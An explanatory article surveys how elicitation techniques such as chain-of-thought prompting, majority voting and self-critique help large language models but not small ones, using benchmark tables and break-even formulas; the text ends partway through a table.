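# Elicitation techniques that help only large language models

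## What it means for a technique to work only in large models

A large language model is a program that continues text, and how well it does a task depends partly on how people use it. People can raise its score by asking it to write out its working before it answers, giving it a calculator, or having it criticise and redo its own draft. These are elicitation techniques, meaning prompts, tools, surrounding software or light further training that people apply after a model's main training to improve its performance. In the early 2020s, researchers noticed that several such techniques helped large models a great deal but did nothing for small ones or made them worse.

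### Models, scale and a running example

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers run a neural network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections) until it predicts that text well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, calls the result a base model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations pretraining takes, counted in FLOP. For most models of the standard design, it is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. "Scale" here means training compute, usually together with the number of parameters.

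Two common ways to adapt a base model to a particular task are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. Few-shot prompting puts a handful of solved examples before a new question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It may not always count as elicitation, since enough of it could teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) classifies training as elicitation if it only improves the reliability of behaviours the base model could already reach, and as creation if it extends the range of behaviours the model can reach.

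Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called GSM8K. It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems, about 1,000 of them held back for testing, and each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. She bakes 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, or 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, so each person gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6.

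A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem in the set, but the models of 2021 fell far short. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from the scores of fine-tuned GPT-3 models (naively, by their own account) that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80%. Much smaller models have since passed that score. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reported 87.8% for a base model with 4 billion parameters, prompted with four worked examples, and 94.4% for one with 235 billion.

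### The benefit of a technique and its four shapes

Take a model of scale S. Write A₁(S) for its accuracy with a technique and A₀(S) for its accuracy without it. The benefit of the technique at that scale is the difference, in percentage points:

B(S) = A₁(S) − A₀(S)

In an early example, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters to write out a full solution before its answer, and it solved 20.6% of the GSM8K test problems. When they fine-tuned the same model to give only the answer, it solved 5.2%. Writing the steps therefore added 15.4 percentage points at this model size and with this kind of fine-tuning.

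The subtraction needs both A₁ and A₀, but published work often reports only one. The Qwen team tested its base models on GSM8K only with worked steps, so 87.8% is an A₁ with no matching A₀. Often it isn't clear which of the two a paper reports. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited thousands of papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, which can write long chains of steps before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on.

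Once both numbers exist for several models, the question is how B changes as S grows.

The simplest possibility is that a technique's benefit stays constant as models get larger. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, found roughly this pattern on GSM8K with two OpenAI models. A plain instruction to think step by step raised gpt-4o-mini from 86% to 91% and the stronger gpt-4o from 88% to 93%. Khan used only 100 problems for each model, so a five-point gain is five problems, and two models are too few to establish a trend. But if a benefit is constant, the gains from scale and technique add up, and a trial on a cheap small model shows how much the technique would help an expensive large one.

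A technique can also help only above a certain model size, and have no effect or do harm below it. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested a technique in which the model reads three sample questions, writes an instruction for that kind of task, and then follows the instruction on new questions. The paper compared this with a baseline that gave the model only a short description of each task, using three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 23 reasoning tasks. The self-written instructions lowered the score by 2.6 points at 8 billion parameters, but raised it by 3.9 at 70 billion and 4.2 at 405 billion. The likely reason is that small models are bad at writing instructions.

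Other benefits shrink as models get larger. When a stronger model, GPT-4o, wrote the instructions, the same three Llama models gained 7.9, 5.3 and 4.0 points, with the largest gain for the smallest model. The 8-billion-parameter model could evidently use good instructions that it could not write for itself, so how the benefit changed with size depended on which model wrote the instructions. Benefits also shrink for a purely arithmetical reason. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so B(S) cannot exceed 100 − A₀(S), and a model that scores 96% unaided can gain at most four points.

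Lastly, a benefit can rise and then fall as models get larger. Khan wrote a stricter prompt for GSM8K, which forbade the model to use common sense or outside knowledge not given in the problem. Compared with plain step-by-step prompting, it scored two points higher on gpt-4o-mini, four higher on gpt-4o and 2.4 lower on the newer gpt-5. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests do not turn up, and she has invited 16, so she needs 12 bags. With the plain prompt, gpt-4o cut the guests to 12 and then multiplied by 0.75 again, which gave nine. The strict rules prevented that. On gpt-5, which seldom made such mistakes, Khan found that the same rules led to over-literal readings. The gpt-5 figure comes from 1,317 problems and is fairly solid, but the other two come from 100 problems each, so the two-point gain amounts to two problems. These models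 also differ in much besides size. However, Chen and colleagues found a similar rise and fall within a single model family. A variant of their technique, in which the model writes a strategy for each sample question before it writes the instruction, added 3.3 points at 8 billion parameters, 6.9 at 70 billion and 3.5 at 405 billion.

In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. A technique therefore interacts with scale unless its effect is the same at every model size.

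### The 2022 definition and its thresholds

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known account of the threshold shape. It defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. It also calls a technique emergent if using it brings no improvement, or does harm, until the model is large enough. In the notation above, B(S) is zero or negative below the threshold and positive at the threshold.

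This condition is weaker than the word "emergent" suggests. The gain need not be large or the change abrupt, and a benefit that rises from nothing but falls at still larger scales would also qualify. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes the 2022 definition of an emergent ability as the one most used in the academic literature, though there are competing definitions. Some critics argue that the jumps are largely due to how researchers score answers, and others would call an ability emergent only after someone has found a mechanism inside the model that explains the new behaviour.

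Wei and colleagues collected 13 cases from the literature of the time. The table lists them in order of parameter count. Google developed LaMDA, PaLM, T5 and FLAN (a fine-tuned LaMDA), and DeepMind developed Gopher.

| Technique | Model family | Parameters | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad: fine-tuning to write intermediate results, 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
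| "Ask me anything": recasting a task as several questions and pooling the answers | EleutherAI | 6 billion | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Supplying reference text for fact checking | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Differentiable search index: training the model to name the relevant document | T5 | 11 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| P(True): asking the model how likely its own answer is to be right | Anthropic | 52 billion | 2.6 × 10²³ |
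| Chain of thought (worked steps before the answer), StrategyQA questions | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought in several languages | PaLM | 62 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought, maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Self-consistency: a majority vote over several chains of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
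| Least-to-most: solving easier sub-problems first | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought from an instruction alone, without examples | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Adding explanations to the examples in a prompt | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |

Different techniques begin to work at very different model sizes. The scratchpad begins to help at 40 million parameters and explanations at 280 billion, 7,000 times as many. (In an appendix, Wei and colleagues give the scratchpad model 57 million parameters instead of 40 million, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Later summaries have tended to overlook these differences. Berti and colleagues, for instance, write that instruction tuning and scratchpads give substantial boosts only above 100 billion parameters, a threshold more than 1,000 times too high for the scratchpad.

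The individual figures are also imprecise, because each is the size of a model that somebody happened to have trained. The Gopher models that Wei and colleagues list have 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so a threshold of "280 billion" could lie anywhere between 7.1 billion and 280 billion. For instruction-following, the literature showed harm at 8 billion parameters and a gain at 68 billion, so the crossing point is somewhere between the two.

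The choice of column, parameters or training compute, also matters. PaLM at 62 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 175 billion took almost the same training compute, because PaLM was trained on more text. The difference between the two measures is much larger for recent models. The Qwen team trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3. By the rule of six, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. That is the same compute as the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA, the size at which chain of thought began to help with maths problems, but the Qwen3 model has roughly a hundredth of the parameters. With worked examples, the Qwen3 model scores 59.6% on GSM8K. The threshold therefore appears to have collapsed when measured in parameters, but it may have barely moved when measured in compute.

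Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability first appears "is not an immutable property of the ability", and that better data, architecture or training could lower it. They pointed out that soon after the 68-billion-parameter result for instruction-following, another group got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes chain of thought as working only in sufficiently large models, and adds that the required size keeps shrinking.

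### Two questions

If the benefit of a technique depends on scale, it is unclear how much each contributed to progress in language models. In the Llama figures, for example, going from the 8-billion model with a short task description to the 405-billion model with self-written instructions raised accuracy by 27.3 points. The technique contributes −2.6 points if it is added before scaling up and +4.2 if it is added after, with scale accounting for the rest. Neither order is more correct, so the first question is whether, and under what conditions, gains from scale can be separated from gains from technique.

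The second question is whether techniques invented in future will keep improving models that already exist. It is the more practical of the two, because companies and governments test models for dangerous abilities before release, using the techniques they have at the time. After that, a model's weights may stay fixed while prompts, tools and harnesses (the software that builds a model's prompts and runs its tool calls) keep improving. The difference between a model's test score and what it could score with better techniques is its elicitation gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that found gains comparable to multiplying training compute by five to twenty. On a benchmark of software engineering tasks, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the advantage of the best outside harness over a basic one at almost 40% in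 late 2024. There have since been signs that the two are converging, though the institute could not determine why. As *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues, a developer's capability test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them if the model turns out to be more capable than the test showed. The most capable models will probably have the largest elicitation gaps if future techniques help only at large scale, and the smallest if the techniques help less as models grow.

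## Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, is the best-documented technique that hurt small models and helped large ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022).

### One prompt, with and without steps

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" opens with an example prompt that contains one solved problem and one new one. In the solved problem, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, so he ends up with 11. In the new one, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. If the prompt solves Roger's problem with just "The answer is 11", the model also gives only an answer and incorrectly says 27. If the prompt adds the working, for Roger's problem only, that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that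 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answers 9.

Written steps help because a language model produces one token at a time, each from a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A model that answers immediately has to do all the arithmetic in very few passes. If it first writes "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 becomes part of the text that it reads on every later pass and can build on. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) connects this to a theorem about transformers, the standard design for language models: a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot complete certain long chains of dependent operations in a single pass. The theorem only applies to prompts far longer than any that could physically exist, so Kurtulush treats it as motivation for the idea and not as a proof.

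A later version of the technique omits the worked examples and just adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as often less effective than examples written for the task. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B scored 43.0% with the phrase alone and 56.5% with eight worked examples (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*).

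### Scores at every model size

Wei and colleagues tested five model families: GPT-3 and Codex (a code-trained relative of GPT-3) from OpenAI, and LaMDA, PaLM and UL2 from Google. They wrote eight example problems by hand and ran each model twice on GSM8K, once with examples that showed only the answers and once with examples that also showed the worked steps.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only (%) | With steps (%) | Benefit (points) |
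|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
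| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

All seven models below 10 billion parameters did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. The losses were small because these models could solve almost nothing to begin with.

The main text of the paper puts the start of the benefit at about 100 billion parameters, and later summaries have often repeated that figure. The table doesn't support it. PaLM tripled its score at 62 billion, and LaMDA gained a little at 68 billion. These two models are almost the same size, yet PaLM gained eight times as much, perhaps in part because Google spent more than twice as much training compute on it. (The GPT-3 sizes are harder to compare, because they probably mix different training recipes.)

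The threshold also depends on the test. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered PaLM 8B's score on GSM8K, but raised it by 4.3 points on MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems, and by 20.1 points on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The number of steps in a problem seems to matter a lot. Writing out steps raised PaLM 62B's score from 7.3% to 73.7% on MAWPS problems that need several operations, but lowered it from 87.9% to 85.6% on those that need only one.

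### What goes wrong in small models

Wei and colleagues describe the small models' chains of thought as fluent but illogical. Some chains also never reached an answer, because the model repeated itself or went off topic. These unfinished chains probably explain some scores that are well below chance. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each, guessing would give 20%, but the smallest LaMDA fell from 23.5% to 8.3% when it wrote steps. A model can only score that low if it often fails to pick any option, so part of the harm in small models comes from unfinished answers, not bad reasoning.

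Larger models made different mistakes than smaller ones. The researchers read 50 wrong solutions by LaMDA 137B and judged 46% of them almost right, apart from an arithmetic error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54% showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. Arithmetic errors alone were a minor cause, since redoing the model's calculations with a calculator raised its GSM8K score only from 14.3% to 17.8%.

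"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" sorts 45 of PaLM 62B's errors into 20 misunderstandings, 18 missing steps and seven others, and checks what PaLM 540B did with the same problems. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the wire to 48 inches and answered 8. In another, a $40 grocery bill has a 25% fee, a $3 delivery charge and a $4 tip added to it, and PaLM 62B left out the tip.

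PaLM 540B fixed a substantial share of all three kinds of error. However, the sample contained only problems that the smaller model had got wrong, so any better model would have appeared to fix many of them. The result is consistent with several skills improving together with scale, but it can't show which of them matters most.

Lin and Huang (2026), in *Where Larger Models Excel*, did a similar comparison with recent models that reason at length. They tested two pairs of models, Qwen3 at 8 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS at 20 and 120 billion, on hard questions in mathematics, science and programming. The larger model in each pair led by only about 6 to 7 points. Lin and Huang then took about 220 questions that the larger model solved much more reliably and had another language model describe why. The most common theme in its descriptions was that larger models first worked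 out the constraints on a solution, whereas smaller ones tended to use trial and error. Its instructions identified the correct solution and asked it to explain why that solution succeeded, so the descriptions may be biased in favor of the larger models. Still, neither model in either pair fails the way the small models of 2022 did.

### Which part of the written steps helps

Generating more text gives a model more forward passes, and so more computation. It also gives the model intermediate results to read and may help it recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing three altered prompts on LaMDA 137B. The model scored 6.5% on GSM8K when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, and 14.3% when they included normal reasoning steps.

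When one prompt had the model write only an equation before its answer, the model scored 5.4% on GSM8K, which was no improvement. Equations did help on easier problem sets. On MAWPS, they raised the model's score from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half the gain from full reasoning steps. A model can evidently go straight from the question to the equation when a problem needs only one or two operations, but for harder problems it seems to need the sentences in between to work out the equation.

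Another prompt replaced the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation would have been, giving the model extra passes with no content. LaMDA scored 6.4%, the same as with no steps. The test is weak because LaMDA had not been trained to use dots. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, cite later work in which models learned to compute with meaningless filler on artificial tasks, though only with intensive training. Their own experiments on ordinary models agree with the original result. With all the numbers masked, longer versions of the same reasoning led to slightly better answers than shorter ones, but filler of the same length recovered none of that gain.

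The last prompt put the reasoning steps after the answer, and LaMDA scored 6.1%. If the steps helped only by bringing up relevant knowledge, examples containing them should have helped whether the steps came before or after the answer. The model has to write the steps first and then use them to reach the answer.

The steps in the worked examples don't have to be correct, though. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the example steps with random ones, leaving only the final answers right, LaMDA 137B's score dropped from 17.1% in their own run of the normal prompt to 14.9%. Yu, He and colleagues (2023) surveyed similar findings in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* and concluded that example steps need to be coherent more than they need to be true. The examples seem mostly to show the model what kind of text to write. This supports calling the technique elicitation,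 since a model could hardly learn arithmetic from eight examples with the wrong numbers.

The wording of the prompt can still matter a great deal for some tasks. When three of the researchers each wrote steps for the same GSM8K examples, LaMDA scored between 14.3% and 17.6%, always well above the baseline. But when Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third person's attempt, the paper might have reported that the model couldn't reverse lists.

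### A break-even model

Some simple arithmetic shows how the same prompt can hurt one model and help another. Suppose that a problem takes k steps, and that a model gets each written step right with probability q. Without steps, it gets the answer right with probability d. If every step has to be right, a written solution succeeds with probability qᵏ, and the benefit of writing steps is

B = qᵏ − d

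Writing steps therefore pays when qᵏ is greater than d.

Suppose a model answers a four-step problem correctly 5% of the time without writing out the steps. If it writes them out, it has to get all four right, so its success rate is q⁴, where q is its chance of getting each step right. Writing out the steps therefore helps only if q is above the fourth root of 0.05, or about 0.47. At q = 0.4, the model succeeds 2.6% of the time, about half its direct score. At q = 0.8 it succeeds 41% of the time, and at q = 0.9, 66%.

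If every GSM8K problem took four steps, PaLM's accuracy with steps would imply a step accuracy q of 0.45 at 8 billion parameters, 0.74 at 62 billion and 0.87 at 540 billion. Its direct scores put the break-even values of q at 0.47, 0.56 and 0.65, so PaLM 8B falls just short and the two larger models are well above. This calculation only re-expresses the published scores, so it doesn't test the model, but it shows that the threshold doesn't require a sudden change in ability, because the benefit can go from slightly negative to large while step accuracy rises gradually.

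A proper test needs scores for problems of different lengths, and Kurtulush provides some for Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba. With steps, the model solved 97.9% of one-step GSM8K problems. If q is 0.979, the formula predicts about 90% for five-step problems and 86% for seven-step ones. The model solved 91.5% of problems with four to six steps and 92.9% of longer ones. The fit is reasonable, given that there were only 14 longer problems.

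The formula fails on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The model solved 88.3% of problems with one equation, so the formula predicts 54% for problems with five, but the model solved 85.1% of those with four to six. Counting equations is a crude way to measure the number of steps, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

When Qwen2.5-32B answered GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning, it solved 54.2% of those that take one step and 7.1% of those that take seven or more. Because accuracy without written reasoning falls so much as problems get longer, chain-of-thought prompting helps most on long problems, even though they offer more chances for error.

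The formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, that q is the same for every step and that a model never recovers from a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)*, which uses the same formula to study long tasks, reports that real models have varying step accuracy and sometimes correct themselves. Relaxing each assumption moves the threshold:

- **Recovery lowers it.** Suppose that a model catches and fixes a fifth of its wrong steps. The effective step accuracy is then q + 0.2(1 − q), and break-even in the four-step example falls from 0.47 to 0.34. A model with q = 0.4 now succeeds 7.3% of the time and gains from writing steps.
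- **Uneven difficulty lowers it too.** If q is 0.7 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, the average is still 0.4, but written solutions succeed 12% of the time instead of 2.6%. Almost all the successes come from the easier half.
- **Declining accuracy raises it.** If later steps are less reliable than early ones, a model needs a better start to break even.
- **Unfinished answers raise it.** If a model reaches a usable answer only 70% of the time, qᵏ has to be multiplied by 0.7.

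So the formula is a fair account of why a threshold exists, but a poor guide to where a particular model will cross it.

### Where steps help and where they don't

Later tests found different thresholds on other tasks. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested PaLM on ten prize-winning tasks from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. In one task, the model must treat "998 + 109" as text and give its first digit, which is 9, but a model that does the sum will answer 1. Each prompt included one worked example, with or without reasoning. Reasoning helped models with at least 8 billion parameters on almost all the tasks. The 1-billion-parameter model often did worse with reasoning, though Google had also trained it on very little text.

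Chain-of-thought prompting thus helped PaLM 8B on these tasks but hurt it on GSM8K. Under the break-even model, the reason may be that the contest selected tasks on which direct answers go wrong, so d was low, and that most of these tasks need only a short argument.

BIG-Bench Hard, which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues assembled in 2022, is a collection of difficult tasks that mostly involve algorithms, arithmetic or logic. In one of them, Formal Fallacies, the model judges whether an argument is valid. *Let's Argue Both Sides* (Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy, 2024) tested newer models on this task without worked examples. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made no difference to the score of Google's Gemma 2B and lowered Gemma 7B's by 2.4 points. It raised the score of Meta's Llama 3 8B by 6 points and Llama 3 70B's by 18.4. When answering directly, three of the four models scored exactly 53.2%,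 which suggests that they gave the same verdict every time. Asking for steps seems to have made the Llama models assess the arguments. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, it changed none of the four scores by more than 1.4 points.

Chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. The technique added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose from 56.1% to 56.8%. They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most of the benefit came from carrying out calculations and keeping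 track of the results, and much less came from making a plan.

Kurtulush found the same division in 2026. Reasoning steps added 54 to 68 points on GSM8K and MATH for three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. Scores on ARC without these steps were already 82% to 95%, which left little room for improvement.

In the same study, explaining before writing code seemed to help only above a certain model size. On 164 short coding problems, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 28.7 points but raised Llama 3.1 8B's by 9.1 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 23.2. This result is uncertain, because the larger Qwen model oddly scored lower than the smaller one when it wrote code directly. A breakdown by difficulty in the same paper also gives much lower direct scores for the larger model than the headline figure. A formatting or scoring problem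 could explain some of the pattern.

### Voting over several chains

A single chain of thought can reach a wrong answer by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore used a method they call self-consistency, in which a model writes 40 solutions to each problem, choosing its words with some randomness, and the most common answer is taken. One problem was to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. PaLM's default solution left out the second stop and gave 40 miles. Other sampled solutions reached 25 miles through different reasoning, and that was the most common answer.

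To win a vote among sampled solutions, the correct answer only needs to be the most common one, even if it falls short of a majority. If it appears in 30% of the solutions and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, it will almost certainly win if there are many samples. If some wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting makes things worse. Voting amplifies a model's existing tendencies, so a model needs a reasonable chance of success before voting helps much.

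On GSM8K, voting added 3.2 points to UL2 20B, 10.6 to LaMDA 137B and 17.9 to PaLM 540B. Wang and colleagues concluded that the gains grow with scale, but on the easier problems of MultiArith, the multi-step part of MAWPS, the same models gained 4.3, 23.9 and 4.6 points. PaLM had little room to improve there because it had already scored 94.7% with a single solution.

Voting can also help on tasks where reasoning in steps lowers accuracy. On RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, PaLM 540B scored 84.8% when answering directly, 79.1% with one chain of thought and 86.3% with voting. The comparison somewhat favors voting, which used 40 attempts while the direct answer used one. Most of the gain usually comes from the first five or ten attempts, so voting over that many would do nearly as well.

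### Models that reason without being asked

The benefit of chain-of-thought prompting can shrink again as models improve, because their scores without it also rise. In Kurtulush's experiments, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen2.5's direct score on GSM8K from 23.1% to 39.9%. Its chain-of-thought score was already near the ceiling and rose only from 91.1% to 93.8%, so the benefit fell from 68.0 points to 53.9. Together with the PaLM results, this suggests that the benefit is negative for small models, rises steeply with size, and then declines as larger models solve more problems without written steps.

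Asking for steps helps less than it used to because models now write them anyway. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did so by default on reasoning problems. To get answers without steps on GSM8K, Kurtulush had to limit the models to 32 tokens. The instruction to think step by step probably added so little to gpt-4o in Khan's test because the model already wrote steps without it.

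Developers have since trained reasoning models to write long chains of thought before every answer, so prompting for one adds little and may hurt performance. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled (2025)*, a guide for life scientists, cites research in which step-by-step prompts lowered reasoning models' scores across a variety of tasks from cognitive psychology. Scores also fell for models without such training, but by less.

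*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When (2025)* follows the official guidelines for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which still recommend adding "Please reason step by step" to mathematical questions. The recommended sentence also specifies how to mark the final answer, so it may be useful mainly for formatting. A prompt can also affect how long a model reasons. In an example from the guide for life scientists, ChatGPT-5 counted references incorrectly after less than five seconds in one conversation and correctly after about 400 seconds in another. The guide recommends telling such models to think hard, though two conversations are only anecdotal evidence.

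Prompting a model to think is also a poor substitute for training it to. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better (2025)* compared the two on general conversation. Llama 3.1 70B did worse when a prompt told it to plan before responding, and it was easily beaten by an 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to think first.

Even in reasoning models, much of the written chain may be unnecessary on some questions. *Reasoning Theater (2026)* used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect its final answer while it was still writing. On MMLU, with versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the answer tended to be detectable earlier in the chain in larger models, though the main difference was between the smallest model and the rest. Written steps add little on MMLU anyway, so the result may not carry over to long calculations.

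Wang and Reid sampled many solutions to each math problem from 25 models and paired longer and shorter ones that followed the same plan. For 13 reasoning models from various developers, the longer solutions to competition problems were no more accurate (a difference of −0.5 points). A group of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from length, apparently because the extra text contained more checking. On the easier GSM8K, length helped some models that had no training in reasoning or had reasoning switched off, adding 7.9 points for Mistral 7B and 4.6 for the smallest Qwen3.

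## Self-critique and self-correction

In self-critique, a model answers a question, judges its own answer, and then revises it or picks a better one from several attempts. Majority voting, by contrast, picks the most common of several answers without examining any of them. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, give an example in which Heather buys two packs of four razors at $4 a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer and a $2 coupon. Asked for the price of each razor, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 counted both packs at full price, subtracted $2 and answered 75 cents. When the same model checked this solution, it noted that the second pack was free. Heather therefore paid $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each.

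A model can make this mistake and still be able to spot it. The usual explanation is that verifying a solution is often easier than finding one, an idea that Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) borrow from computer science in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. But a faulty check may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The break-even condition

Suppose that a model gets a fraction a of questions right on its first attempt and then reviews every answer. The review turns a fraction r of the wrong answers into right ones and a fraction f of the right answers into wrong ones. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total, so the net gain in accuracy is

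(1 − a)r − af

If a model's accuracy before review is 60% (a = 0.6), and the review corrects 10% of its wrong answers (r = 0.1) but makes 10% of its right answers wrong (f = 0.1), the model gains 4 correct answers in every 100 and loses 6, so accuracy falls by 2 points. If r is 0.3 and f is 0.05, it gains 12 and loses 3, so accuracy rises by 9 points.

Review therefore raises accuracy only when r/f is greater than a/(1 − a). This threshold is 1.5 for a model that starts at 60% and 9 for one that starts at 90%, because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. The threshold is only 0.25 for a model that starts at 20%, but weak models are worse at judging and revising answers.

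Both rates depend on those two skills. The repair rate r is the chance that the model flags a wrong answer, multiplied by the chance that its revision fixes it. A model that flags half of its wrong answers and fixes a fifth of those has r = 0.1. The rate f is the chance that the model flags a right answer, multiplied by the chance that its revision breaks it.

Choosing among several attempts is less demanding than revising one. Suppose that a fraction a of a model's attempts at a question are right, and that the model discards the attempts it judges wrong. If it keeps right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability s, the share of right answers among those it keeps is

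at / (at + (1 − a)s)

This exceeds a whenever t exceeds s, which means the model only has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones, however accurate it was to begin with. With a = 0.6, t = 0.9 and s = 0.7, accuracy rises to about 66%, even though the model accepts most of its wrong answers. If the same model revised the answers it flagged, it would revise 12 wrong answers and 6 right ones in every 100. Its accuracy would then rise only if it fixed wrong answers at more than half the rate at which it broke right ones.

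### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much models gain by choosing among their own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the change in average accuracy when a model's answers are filtered by its own judgements. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible on that question, then averages over questions. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from 60% to 70%, the gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 10/40, or 25%.

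The experiments used base models from several families, including Qwen, Llama and 01.AI's Yi, because further training might already have taught a model to check its own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. Song and colleagues tried several ways of judging. In one, the model immediately labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" was the score. In another, it reasoned first and then gave a mark out of ten. A third was a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

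The table shows the results for the Qwen-1.5 family on GSM8K when the filter kept answers with a mark of at least eight.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
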